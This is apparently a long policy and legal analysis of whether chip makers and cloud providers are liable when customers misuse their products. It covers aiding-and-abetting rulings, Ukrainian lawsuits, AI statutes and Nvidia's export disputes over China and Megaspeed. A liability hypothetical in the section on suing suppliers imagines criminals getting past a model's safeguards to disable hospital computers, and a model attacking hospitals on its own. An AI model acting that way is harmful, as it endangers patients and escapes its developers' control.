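In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court gave its fullest recent account of what it means to aid and abet a wrong. An Islamic State gunman killed Nawras Alassaf in an Istanbul nightclub on January 1, 2017. Alassaf's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law that lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to it. The family said the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and that the companies' algorithms recommended its posts.

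The Court started from a test in *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), which requires a plaintiff to prove three things:

1. The person whom the defendant helped committed a wrong.
2. The defendant was generally aware of playing a part in illegal activity.
3. The defendant knowingly gave substantial help with the wrong itself.

In *Halberstam*, a woman kept the accounts for her partner, a burglar, and handled payments for the goods he stole. During one break-in he killed a man. She hadn't known about the killing in advance, but she had helped the burglary business for five years, and the court made her liable for the full $5.7 million award. In assessing her help, the court considered the nature of the crime, how much she helped and for how long, whether she was present, her relationship with the burglar and her state of mind.

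All nine justices ruled for the technology companies. They said liability depended on whether the companies had consciously and culpably taken part in the nightclub attack. The companies had given the Islamic State the same service as their billions of other users, and had no legal duty to remove its members. Justice Clarence Thomas compared them with phone companies, which nobody holds liable when criminals arrange a drug deal by phone. He said a company might still be liable if it provided an ordinary service in an unusual way, sold dangerous goods, or gave a group such pervasive help that it was effectively aiding everything the group did.

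The Court applied the same reasoning to manufacturers in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). Mexico said American gunmakers knew that certain dealers were selling to traffickers who armed drug cartels, and kept supplying those dealers anyway. A 2005 law protects gunmakers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns, unless they knowingly break a gun-sale law and the violation causes the harm. Mexico therefore had to show that the gunmakers aided the dealers' illegal sales.

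The Court again ruled unanimously for the companies. Mexico hadn't identified particular criminal sales that the manufacturers assisted, and most manufacturers sold through independent distributors, not directly to the dealers. The manufacturers' failure to impose stricter rules on dealers was only a failure to act. Mexico also objected to models designed to appeal to cartel members, such as a pistol decorated with the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata, but Justice Elena Kagan pointed out that law-abiding customers might like them too.

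Under these rulings, treating all customers alike helps protect a supplier from liability. Twitter and the gunmakers benefited from this, and a chip supplier that sells standard products on standard terms could use the same defense. Critics can fairly object that this gives suppliers a reason to avoid learning about their customers. But if knowing in general that some customers commit crimes were enough for liability, every phone company and bank could be held liable for its customers' crimes. Both rulings interpret federal statutes, so a state court could be more generous to victims under its own law.

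### Cisco and the Golden Shield

Cisco, the American network equipment company, faced the more serious accusation that it had designed a product specifically to help persecute the plaintiffs, who were members of Falun Gong, a Chinese spiritual movement. According to their complaint, Cisco engineers in the United States helped create the Golden Shield, a surveillance system that China used to find Falun Gong members, thousands of whom it then tortured. Chinese engineers couldn't build the system themselves at the time, and Cisco's marketing materials promised to adapt it to the campaign against Falun Gong. *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (Sherman, 2026) reports that Cisco said in a 2008 presentation that its products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web.

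In *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ended the lawsuit in June without deciding whether these allegations were true or whether they would make Cisco complicit. Most of the claims relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring some claims about violations of international law in American courts. The Court held, by six votes to three, that judges can't create new kinds of lawsuit under this statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that only Congress should create them and that such cases can interfere with foreign policy. She also reasoned that if victims can't sue for the violation itself, they can't sue someone for assisting it.

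One plaintiff also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which covers anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. Eight justices agreed that this wording doesn't cover people who only help the torturer. Barrett's main reason was that Congress didn't mention aiding and abetting in the act, though it had in other laws.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that everyone agreed the alleged conduct would violate international law. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech to* (2026), David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, criticizes the Court for not letting the lower courts examine the claims. He had supported the plaintiffs in a brief. From the companies' side, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability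 for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026) says such suits are costly and can drag on for years regardless of merit. The Falun Gong members first brought theirs in 2011.

A company that built an AI surveillance cluster for a foreign police force would now face little legal risk under these two statutes. It could still face prosecution, export-control penalties, or a lawsuit under a state's ordinary negligence law.

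### American chips in Russian weapons

In December 2025, Ukrainians injured or bereaved by Russian missiles and drones filed five negligence lawsuits in Dallas against Texas Instruments, Intel, AMD and the distributor Mouser Electronics. The plaintiffs alleged that the companies sold chips to intermediaries they knew, or should have known, were passing them on to Russia (Curriden, 2025). One suit concerned an attack on a large children's hospital.

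The companies replied that the plaintiffs couldn't show whose chips were in the weapons that hurt them. *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits* (Curriden, 2026) describes a hearing where a lawyer for Texas Instruments argued that many manufacturers' parts turn up in Russian missiles, and that the plaintiffs had to prove the chips got there through the companies' misconduct. The defendants also said Russia could legally buy many of these parts before the 2022 sanctions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US tech giants fight lawsuit claiming their chips power Russian strikes* (2026).

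The plaintiffs compared the chipmakers to companies that fueled opioid addiction by ignoring warning signs about their customers. They pointed to export rules that require sellers to know their customers and look for red flags. When Judge Sidney Fitzwater asked how anyone would know what ordinary care meant for a chip seller, the plaintiffs' lawyer answered, "Expert testimony and common sense."

Judge Fitzwater dismissed the claims on July 1, 2026. Curriden (2026) reports in *Judge* that Fitzwater found the plaintiffs hadn't adequately alleged that the companies' conduct caused their injuries, but rejected the companies' argument that federal law displaced the state-law claims. Other judges don't have to follow his ruling, but it suggests that a compute supplier can't count on federal export rules to protect it from a state negligence claim.

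To prove causation in Texas, a plaintiff must show both that the harm wouldn't have happened without the defendant's carelessness and that the carelessness was a substantial factor in causing it. In *Werner v. Blake*, decided in June 2025, the Texas Supreme Court considered a pickup that lost control on an icy highway and crossed the median into the path of a Werner truck. The jury had found that the truck was going too fast for the ice, but the court ruled for Werner because the pickup's loss of control was the real cause of the crash. Gibson Dunn's *Texas Supreme Court Holds That Plaintiffs Must Prove Defendant’s Negligence A Substantial* (2025) quotes the opinion's requirement that a liable party be "actually responsible for the ultimate harm". A chip seller can similarly argue that the Russian military was responsible for its own attacks.

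A newer case may avoid some of these problems. In August 2026 Ukrainian civilians sued Ubiquiti, a New York network equipment maker, for allegedly helping to power the communications network that Russia uses to hunt civilians with drones, according to MLex's *Ubiquiti sued in US for allegedly supplying Russian war effort in Ukraine* (2026). A company's role in a whole network may be easier to trace than a chip inside a destroyed missile. DiCello Levitt's *Complaint* (2026) includes claims of negligent entrustment (handing something to a person likely to misuse it) and defective design. The design claims concern the product itself, so they depend less on what Ubiquiti knew about each buyer.

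### When a sound component ends up in a dangerous product

A company that makes a sound, general-purpose component is usually not liable when another company builds it into a dangerous product. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, set out the rule in 1998 with two exceptions. The component maker is liable if:

- the component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm; or
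- the maker substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, and the integration makes the product defective and causes the harm.

The second exception can apply when a supplier helps redesign the product around its part, but making a part to a customer's specifications isn't enough. California's Supreme Court added in *Ramos v. Brenntag* (2016) that the rule doesn't protect a supplier whose material directly injures someone during its intended use. In that case, a worker said fumes from metals he was melting had damaged his lungs.

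DuPont's experience with jaw implants is a good argument for the rule. A small company called Vitek made the implants, each with a few cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. When the implants broke apart inside patients and Vitek went bankrupt, the patients sued DuPont. DuPont won nearly every case, but defending the lawsuits cost far more than it had earned from the sales, and it stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. Congress passed a law in 1998 to protect suppliers of implant materials so that patients could still get other devices.

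This argument is weaker for compute. A cloud provider can earn billions of dollars from one large developer, so it could afford more checking and insurance than DuPont could for a few cents of Teflon. But a second reason for the rule is that the company designing the finished product knows most about how to make it safe. A chip designer can test whether an accelerator multiplies correctly, but that won't show what a developer's model will do.

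Product liability law fits rented compute poorly, since American courts mostly apply it to goods and a cloud provider sells a service. The European Union has widened its rules to treat software as a product and some connected digital services as components. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, but a component's maker is liable only if the component is defective.

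### Where AI laws put their duties

California's SB 1047 would have regulated cloud providers directly. Most of its rules were for developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train, but it also covered anyone operating a large computing cluster. If a customer rented enough capacity to train such a model, the operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether the customer planned to train one, keep records, and be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly. The state could have fined an operator $50,000 for a first violation and up to $10 million for a series of related ones.

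The bill defined a large cluster as one capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s at their peak speed. At 40% of that speed, the smallest such cluster could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about a month. The threshold would have covered the largest rentals of 2024, but it might have missed many important models since then, including most of Anthropic's 2026 releases.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that it focused on the largest and most expensive models even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a developer was using its model in a risky setting. He didn't single out the bill's duties on cluster operators, but the state's next attempt, SB 53, left them out.

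| Law | Who has the main duties | What a provider that only rents out machines must do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Check large customers, keep records and be able to shut them down |
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, especially those with over $500 million in revenue | Nothing |
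| New York's RAISE Act (due to take effect in January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Nothing |
| EU AI Act (in stages since 2025) | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations, and companies that provide or use high-risk systems | Little, unless it supplies a service built into a high-risk system |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. It has similar requirements but generally gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

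The EU AI Act is broader. It requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft, but it mostly doesn't cover the companies that sell them compute. One provision requires anyone who supplies tools, services or components for a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information it needs. This provision might cover a cloud service built into such a system, but it probably wouldn't cover renting out machines for training.

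Lawmakers sensibly focus on developers, who decide how to train, test and release a model. But regulators then have to know who the developers are, and a careless or secretive developer may not report itself. Its cloud provider may be the only other company that knows a large training run is happening. SB 1047 would have required that provider to identify the customer.

A company like Google, which both rents out compute and develops its own models, has a developer's duties for the models it develops. None of these laws makes it responsible for a customer's model merely because the customer uses its machines.

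### Suing the suppliers after a disaster

Suppose a developer rents 20,000 standard accelerators from a cloud provider and trains a model on them. The developer then runs the model on the same machines and sells access. Criminals get past the model's safeguards and use it to disable computers at 100 Texas hospitals, causing many deaths and $5 billion of damage. The cloud provider and the chip designer had read general warnings about AI and cyberattacks, but knew nothing about these criminals. The developer can't pay, so the victims sue its suppliers.

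| Test | Claim against the cloud provider | Claim against the chip designer |
|---|---|---|
| Zyklon B trials: knowing supply for a crime | Fails, because it didn't know about the attack | Fails for the same reason |
| Opioid rules: duty to stop suspicious orders | Fails without a similar law for compute | Fails for the same reason |
| *Taamneh*: conscious participation | Probably fails, because it gave an ordinary service | Fails, because its help was even more remote |
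| *Smith & Wesson*: help with an identified crime | Probably fails, although it dealt directly with the developer | Fails, much as the claim against the gunmakers did |
| *Cisco*: suits for violations of international law | Fails, even if foreign victims sue | Fails, even if foreign victims sue |
| Texas negligence law | Difficult, but the victims' best chance | Probably fails on causation |
| Component rule | Fails, since the service wasn't defective and the provider didn't design the model | Fails if the chips worked properly |
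| AI statutes | No duty to break, though SB 1047 would have created one | No duty to break, even under SB 1047 |

Aiding-and-abetting claims face a further problem in this case because the cloud provider's customer was the developer, which may have been careless without intending any crime. The victims would have to show either that the provider knowingly helped the developer do something wrongful, or that it knowingly helped criminals it had never heard of. If the model had attacked the hospitals without anyone telling it to, there might be no criminal for the provider to have helped.

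A negligence claim doesn't require that kind of knowledge. The victims could say that a careful provider would have asked for the developer's safety tests before renting out so many machines. Unlike the Ukrainian plaintiffs, they could prove whose hardware ran the model, because the provider has records. The provider would reply that the developer and the criminals were the real causes, and that the developer would have rented from another cloud if asked for those tests. Although that reply doesn't settle whether the rental was wrong, it could matter in court because the victims must prove that more care would have prevented the attack.

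The choice of claim also affects how much a provider owes. Under Texas law, a defendant that is at most half responsible usually pays only its own share of a negligence award. If a jury assigned the provider 10% of the responsibility for $5 billion in damages, the provider would owe $500 million. If a court found that the provider had aided the attack, as in *Halberstam*, the provider could owe the full $5 billion.

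The provider's position would be much worse if it found out while the attack was still going on. Suppose the FBI tells the provider's managers which account the criminals are using, and the managers leave the machines running for another day to avoid upsetting a large customer. They would know about a particular crime, be supplying the machines that made it possible, and be able to stop it. That is much closer to Tesch's conduct than to Twitter's, and even a cautious court might let a jury decide whether the provider had aided the attack. Damages for negligence might cover only the harm from that extra day.

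The chip designer couldn't switch the machines off, so the same phone call would change little for it. The designer would face more legal risk if its engineers had helped design the model or its safeguards, because that could count as substantial participation in the finished product. Selling safety products is another risk. If a developer relied on a monitor like the one in Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform and a defect made it fail, the victims could sue over the monitor itself, and the component rule wouldn't protect its maker.

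## Nvidia, China and the argument over sales to rival states

Since 2022 the United States has restricted which accelerators Nvidia can sell to China. Officials fear that the chips will strengthen a rival state's AI industry and military. Nvidia argues that the restrictions mainly help Huawei, its largest Chinese competitor. Both sides have been making predictions for years, and some can now be checked against what happened.

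### US limits since 2022

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a license to export Nvidia's best chips, the A100 and H100, to China. The rule applied only to chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly but did arithmetic about as fast as the originals. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

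In October 2023 the department stopped considering data exchange and began scoring chips mainly on arithmetic:

**total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits**

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The 2023 rule restricts data center chips that score 4,800 or more, and some that score above 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored just under 2,400.

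| Chip | Score | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 15,800 | 3.4 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 4.0 | Allowed until April 2025, then by license |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | Case by case since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8.0 | Not allowed |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 3.2 | Chinese product |

The H20 runs finished models better than its score suggests, because that work depends heavily on memory speed. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license for the H20 too, which led to Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge. The administration relented in July, and in August President Trump said Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, down from the 20% he had first asked for. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the three months to October 2025, partly because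 Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying them.

In December 2025 Trump offered to allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China in return for a 25% cut. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration charges an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Washington was still considering H200 sales case by case in December 2026.

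These payments make sales to China less profitable for Nvidia. Suppose an H200 sells for $30,000 and costs Nvidia $7,500 to make. Nvidia earns $22,500 on it elsewhere, but $18,000 in China if the US government takes 15% of the price, and $15,000 if it takes 25%. Critics point out that a fee doesn't make a dangerous sale safer, and that it gives the government a financial reason to approve one.

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department extended its limits to chips outside China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license for accelerators in any data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. They also need a license to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

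Nvidia's $130 billion revenue forecast for the quarter to January 2027 includes no data center compute revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The reason could be US export controls or Beijing's control over what Chinese companies import.

### The case for selling

Huang, White House AI chief David Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick have all defended some sales to China. Their argument is roughly:

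1. Chinese developers will buy accelerators from someone.
2. If they buy Nvidia's, they keep writing software for CUDA and depend on American technology.
3. Nvidia can spend the profit on research that keeps the United States ahead.
4. If Nvidia can't sell in China, Huawei gets a protected market, which pays for better chips that it can then sell around the world.
5. So selling to China strengthens the United States.

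In July 2025 Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack". He proposed selling them only chips well behind Nvidia's best. That would give them a reason to stay with Nvidia but not the means to overtake American developers.

### The case against selling

Anthropic and many members of Congress reply:

1. Compute is what Chinese developers lack most.
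2. Huawei can't make enough chips to fill the gap, so American sales would increase China's total.
3. Nobody outside China can rule out military use.
4. China's dependence on American chips hasn't lasted, because Beijing treats imports as a stopgap while it builds replacements.
5. So selling to China helps a rival catch up in return for temporary profits.

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared selling such chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these sales, since it competes with Chinese developers and needs the same scarce chips.

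The opponents in Congress include Republican senators Jim Banks, Tom Cotton, Dave McCormick and Pete Ricketts, and Democratic senators Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim. The three Democrats held a news conference about Trump's September 2026 meeting with Xi Jinping. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes the news conference as part of an effort to pressure the president.

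In the survey Banks cited, 57% of respondents supported strict limits on selling China the most advanced AI chips and 36% opposed them, according to Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Banks says over 60% of Americans think the country shouldn't send China its best chips, but the 64% who took his side were answering a broader question, about whether trade policy should put preventing a Chinese military advantage ahead of American companies' sales.

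Part of the disagreement is about timing. Amodei expects extremely powerful AI within a few years, so he cares most about how much compute China has until then. Someone who expects a contest lasting decades has more reason to worry about what Huawei will be able to make in 2040.

### How much Huawei can make

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 805,000, partly because Huawei had a stockpile of circuits made by TSMC. TSMC had supplied them to another Chinese chip designer, apparently without knowing that Huawei would get them.

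The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The table converts these figures to H100-equivalents using the scores above.

| Source of chips for China | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's expected H20 sales in 2024 | about 1,000,000 | 150,000 |
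| Smuggling in 2024, middle estimate | 140,000 | 140,000 if all were H100s |
| Huawei in 2025, Kessler's maximum | 200,000 | 150,000 |
| Huawei in 2025, SemiAnalysis's estimate | 805,000 | 610,000 |
| A hypothetical H200 order | 400,000 | 400,000 |

Even the higher estimate for Huawei is less than 4% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in use worldwide at the end of 2025. If Kessler was right, Huawei's production for the whole year about equaled a year of smuggling. The range for smuggling is so wide that this comparison could easily be off several-fold.

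The effect of selling H200s depends on whether they replace Huawei's chips or add to them. If Huawei sells everything it makes anyway, 400,000 H200s give China another 400,000 H100-equivalents. If each H200 replaces a 910C, China gains only about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Huawei loses 400,000 sales. The claim that American sales deny Huawei a market assumes something close to the second case.

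The evidence from 2025 fits the first case better. SemiAnalysis thought a shortage of high-bandwidth memory was limiting Huawei's production, so the company could not meet demand. Huawei's plans were also modest. In September 2025 it announced that its main AI chip for 2026 would perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as an H100. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei would produce 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027. McGuire supports export controls, but Huawei's announcement is consistent with his estimates.

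If Huawei solves its manufacturing problems, it will have to compete for customers, and Nvidia's argument will become much stronger. An H200 sold in China would then cost Huawei revenue it could have spent on its next chip.

### What Chinese developers say they lack

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In December 2025, DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to training with less compute. A month later Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years at 20% or less.

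Tencent's statements have been more mixed. In August 2025 its president, Martin Lau, said it had enough chips to train its models. Three months later the company said it would spend less than planned that year because it couldn't get enough AI chips.

Chinese companies may exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weak model or to persuade officials to allow imports. But a shortage at home would explain why they rent machines abroad. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the November rule will hurt Chinese companies that train models in data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand.

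The shortage hasn't left Chinese developers far behind. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. That is consistent with estimates that losing half its compute would set a developer back about five months. Opponents of sales can reasonably argue that a seven-month lead is worth protecting, but controls haven't kept China out of the race.

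### Whether dependence lasts

Chinese developers have had trouble giving up Nvidia's chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, failed repeatedly, and gone back to Nvidia's for training. But in January 2026 another Chinese developer, Zhipu, said it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei hardware.

Beijing has also pushed companies away from Nvidia. In July 2025 it summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied. In September regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another chip Nvidia had made for China. Huang said the following month that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced accelerators had fallen from 95% to zero. So even if the United States allows exports, Beijing can still protect the Chinese market for Huawei.

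Nvidia can fairly reply that its strategy never had a proper chance. The United States blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, then agreed in July to allow them again. No Chinese company would want to build its business on a chip it might lose access to in three months. But Chinese dependence on American chips is useful to Washington mainly because it can threaten to cut off supplies, and that threat makes Chinese companies look for another supplier.

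A supplier can also become dependent on its customer's government. *Nvidia Mess Grows With News of Secret Deal With China* (Barmann, 2026) summarizes a CBS News report, based on closed-door testimony by Nvidia's chief lawyer, about Nvidia's 2020 purchase of the Israeli networking company Mellanox. Nvidia reportedly made a binding agreement with the Chinese government not to move Mellanox to the United States and to keep selling its technology to China. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, accused American companies of quietly accepting Beijing's demands while attacking American restrictions.

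China's competition regulator publicly announced in 2020 that it had approved the merger on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers. Governments often attach conditions to mergers, but this condition committed Nvidia to selling technology that its own government might later want to restrict.

### Military use

In July 2025 Huang said the US government needn't worry about the Chinese military using Nvidia's chips, because the military couldn't rely on technology that Washington might cut off. That risk is a sensible reason for an army not to build its main systems around the chips, but a weaker reason not to use them for research, where losing access would be inconvenient but not disastrous.

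The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the Justice Department alleges a company owned by one of the defendants develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. If true, this would link the alleged smuggling to a military supplier through its owner, but it wouldn't show that anyone used the chips to design a weapon.

The risk of military use is a good reason not to sell to a suspicious buyer, but limiting total sales does less to reduce that risk. A research project might need only 1,000 accelerators, less than 1% of the middle estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. Limits on total sales do much more to restrain companies that need hundreds of thousands of chips to develop and run frontier models.

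### Whether Nvidia needs the money for research

The claim that Chinese sales fund American research is the weakest part of the case for selling, because a company short of research money would have cut share purchases and dividends first. NVIDIA spent $28.1 billion on them in the October quarter, about three times its operating expenses. In September its board authorized another $150 billion of share purchases.

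In 2025 Huang valued China's AI chip market at about $50 billion a year. If Nvidia captured all of it at a 75% gross margin and gave the US government 25% of the revenue, it would keep $25 billion a year in gross profit. That is less than it paid out to shareholders in three months. During a shortage it would gain less, because some of these sales would replace sales to other customers.

### What counts as knowing

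A supplier that ships a restricted chip directly to China without a license breaks the law, and the government can fine it even for an honest mistake. Cases are harder when a supplier legally sells the chip to a company in another country and that company then sends it to China. The supplier's liability then depends mainly on what it knew.

The Export Administration Regulations, the main US export rules, define knowledge to include both certainty that something is happening and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A supplier that sees a warning sign has to resolve it before going ahead with the sale, and can't tell its sales staff to stop asking questions.

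This is a much lower standard than the conscious participation that American courts require for aiding and abetting. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction. A criminal conviction requires a willful violation and can bring up to 20 years in prison. In July 2025 Cadence, an American chip design software company, agreed to plead guilty and pay over $140 million for sales to a Chinese military university, which some of its employees had known was the real customer.

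### What Nvidia knew about Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore data center company, bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors allege that servers containing Nvidia technology went to China on Megaspeed's behalf. The company denies wrongdoing.

The Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024. According to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), the department asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. Nvidia therefore knew by then, at the latest, that investigators were interested in this customer. Huang said publicly the same month that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, although he may have spoken before the request arrived.

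In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and federal agents inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then one of its executives. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) links to Jensen Huang's explanation that Nvidia acted because Megaspeed wouldn't open some boxes. A customer's refusal to allow an inspection is a clear warning to its supplier, so the legal question is when Nvidia first saw signs like this and what it sold afterwards.

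To its credit, Nvidia reacted within about a month of the records request. Less is publicly known about the earlier period. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) cites reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, and notes that the US government hasn't said how much of this came before the listing. At $50,000 each, $4.8 billion would buy about 96,000 accelerators. Orders that large justify careful checks even without a warning.

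The Commerce and Justice departments disclosed most of this chronology in a joint statement on November 16, 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China. If Commerce had good evidence in 2024 and didn't warn Nvidia, it shares responsibility for the sales that followed.

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, had helped Chinese companies evade American export controls. Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's chips. Singapore's police confirmed that they were also investigating the company. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted, and Megaspeed said it complied with the law.

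The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness. Sources told ABC News that the company is not the subject of the investigation (*Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe*, 2026). In prepared remarks to House lawmakers, Huang said Nvidia had obeyed export law and hadn't sold restricted chips to customers it believed would divert them. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed hadn't diverted any. But the legal definition of knowledge is wider than belief, so a supplier that ignored strong signs of diversion could be liable even if it never believed the customer was diverting chips.

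On December 3, 2026, Huang testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee. He accepted that computers containing Nvidia's chips were reaching China illegally, but maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said diversion was hard to control because it probably happened at Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of spending years boosting Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*) and asked why the government had let him.

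Five days later the US Department of Justice announced charges against Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive (*Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). It added him to a case it had brought in March against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a cofounder of the server maker Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and others. Prosecutors allege that Shao financed server purchases for Megaspeed and its customers, coordinated shipments to China and hid who the real buyers were. They say some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Liaw is awaiting trial and that the department considers Shao and Chang fugitives. Another defendant, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, has pleaded guilty.

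The charges don't accuse Nvidia or Huang of direct involvement, and the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law. If the allegations are true, people further down the supply chain were hiding the destination, which makes it more plausible that Nvidia didn't know. That would still leave open whether Nvidia's staff saw warnings about Megaspeed before June 2025. Nvidia's internal records could help answer that, and investigators may now be getting some of them.

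Nvidia's board has formed a committee of independent directors to oversee export compliance, and the company is recruiting its first chief compliance officer. The November rule may matter more for future sales. An exporter now usually needs a government license before sending advanced chips to a company like Megaspeed in Singapore, whatever the supplier knows about the buyer.

### Nvidia's lobbying and the bills in Congress

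In 2025 Nvidia led a successful campaign against the Gain AI Act, which would have required chip suppliers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia said no American customer was going without chips because of its Chinese sales. Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill, which would have given them priority in buying scarce accelerators. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the White House backed Nvidia's effort to remove the bill from that year's defense package.

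Nvidia's position in Congress has since weakened. In July 2026, lawmakers began adding three new export bills to the annual defense bill, despite Beijing's objection that they threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). After Huang's resignation, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was a growing consensus for limiting chip exports (Daily Maverick, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom*, 2026). Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the bills just before Huang's public testimony.

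| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months |
| Chip Security Act | Require ways to check where exported chips are |
| Match Act | Tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, including ASML's |

By December 9, 2026, all three were in the House's final version of the defense bill. The bill was not yet law, but The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within days.

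The AI Overwatch Act would cost Nvidia little at first, because the US government already keeps Blackwell chips out of China and Nvidia's forecast includes no Chinese data center compute revenue. The act would mainly restrict the president. Trump has already reversed his policy on the H20 and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China for a share of the revenue. Under the act, he couldn't offer Xi access to Blackwell as part of a trade deal while the ban lasted.

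## What suppliers can find out about customers and what they can refuse

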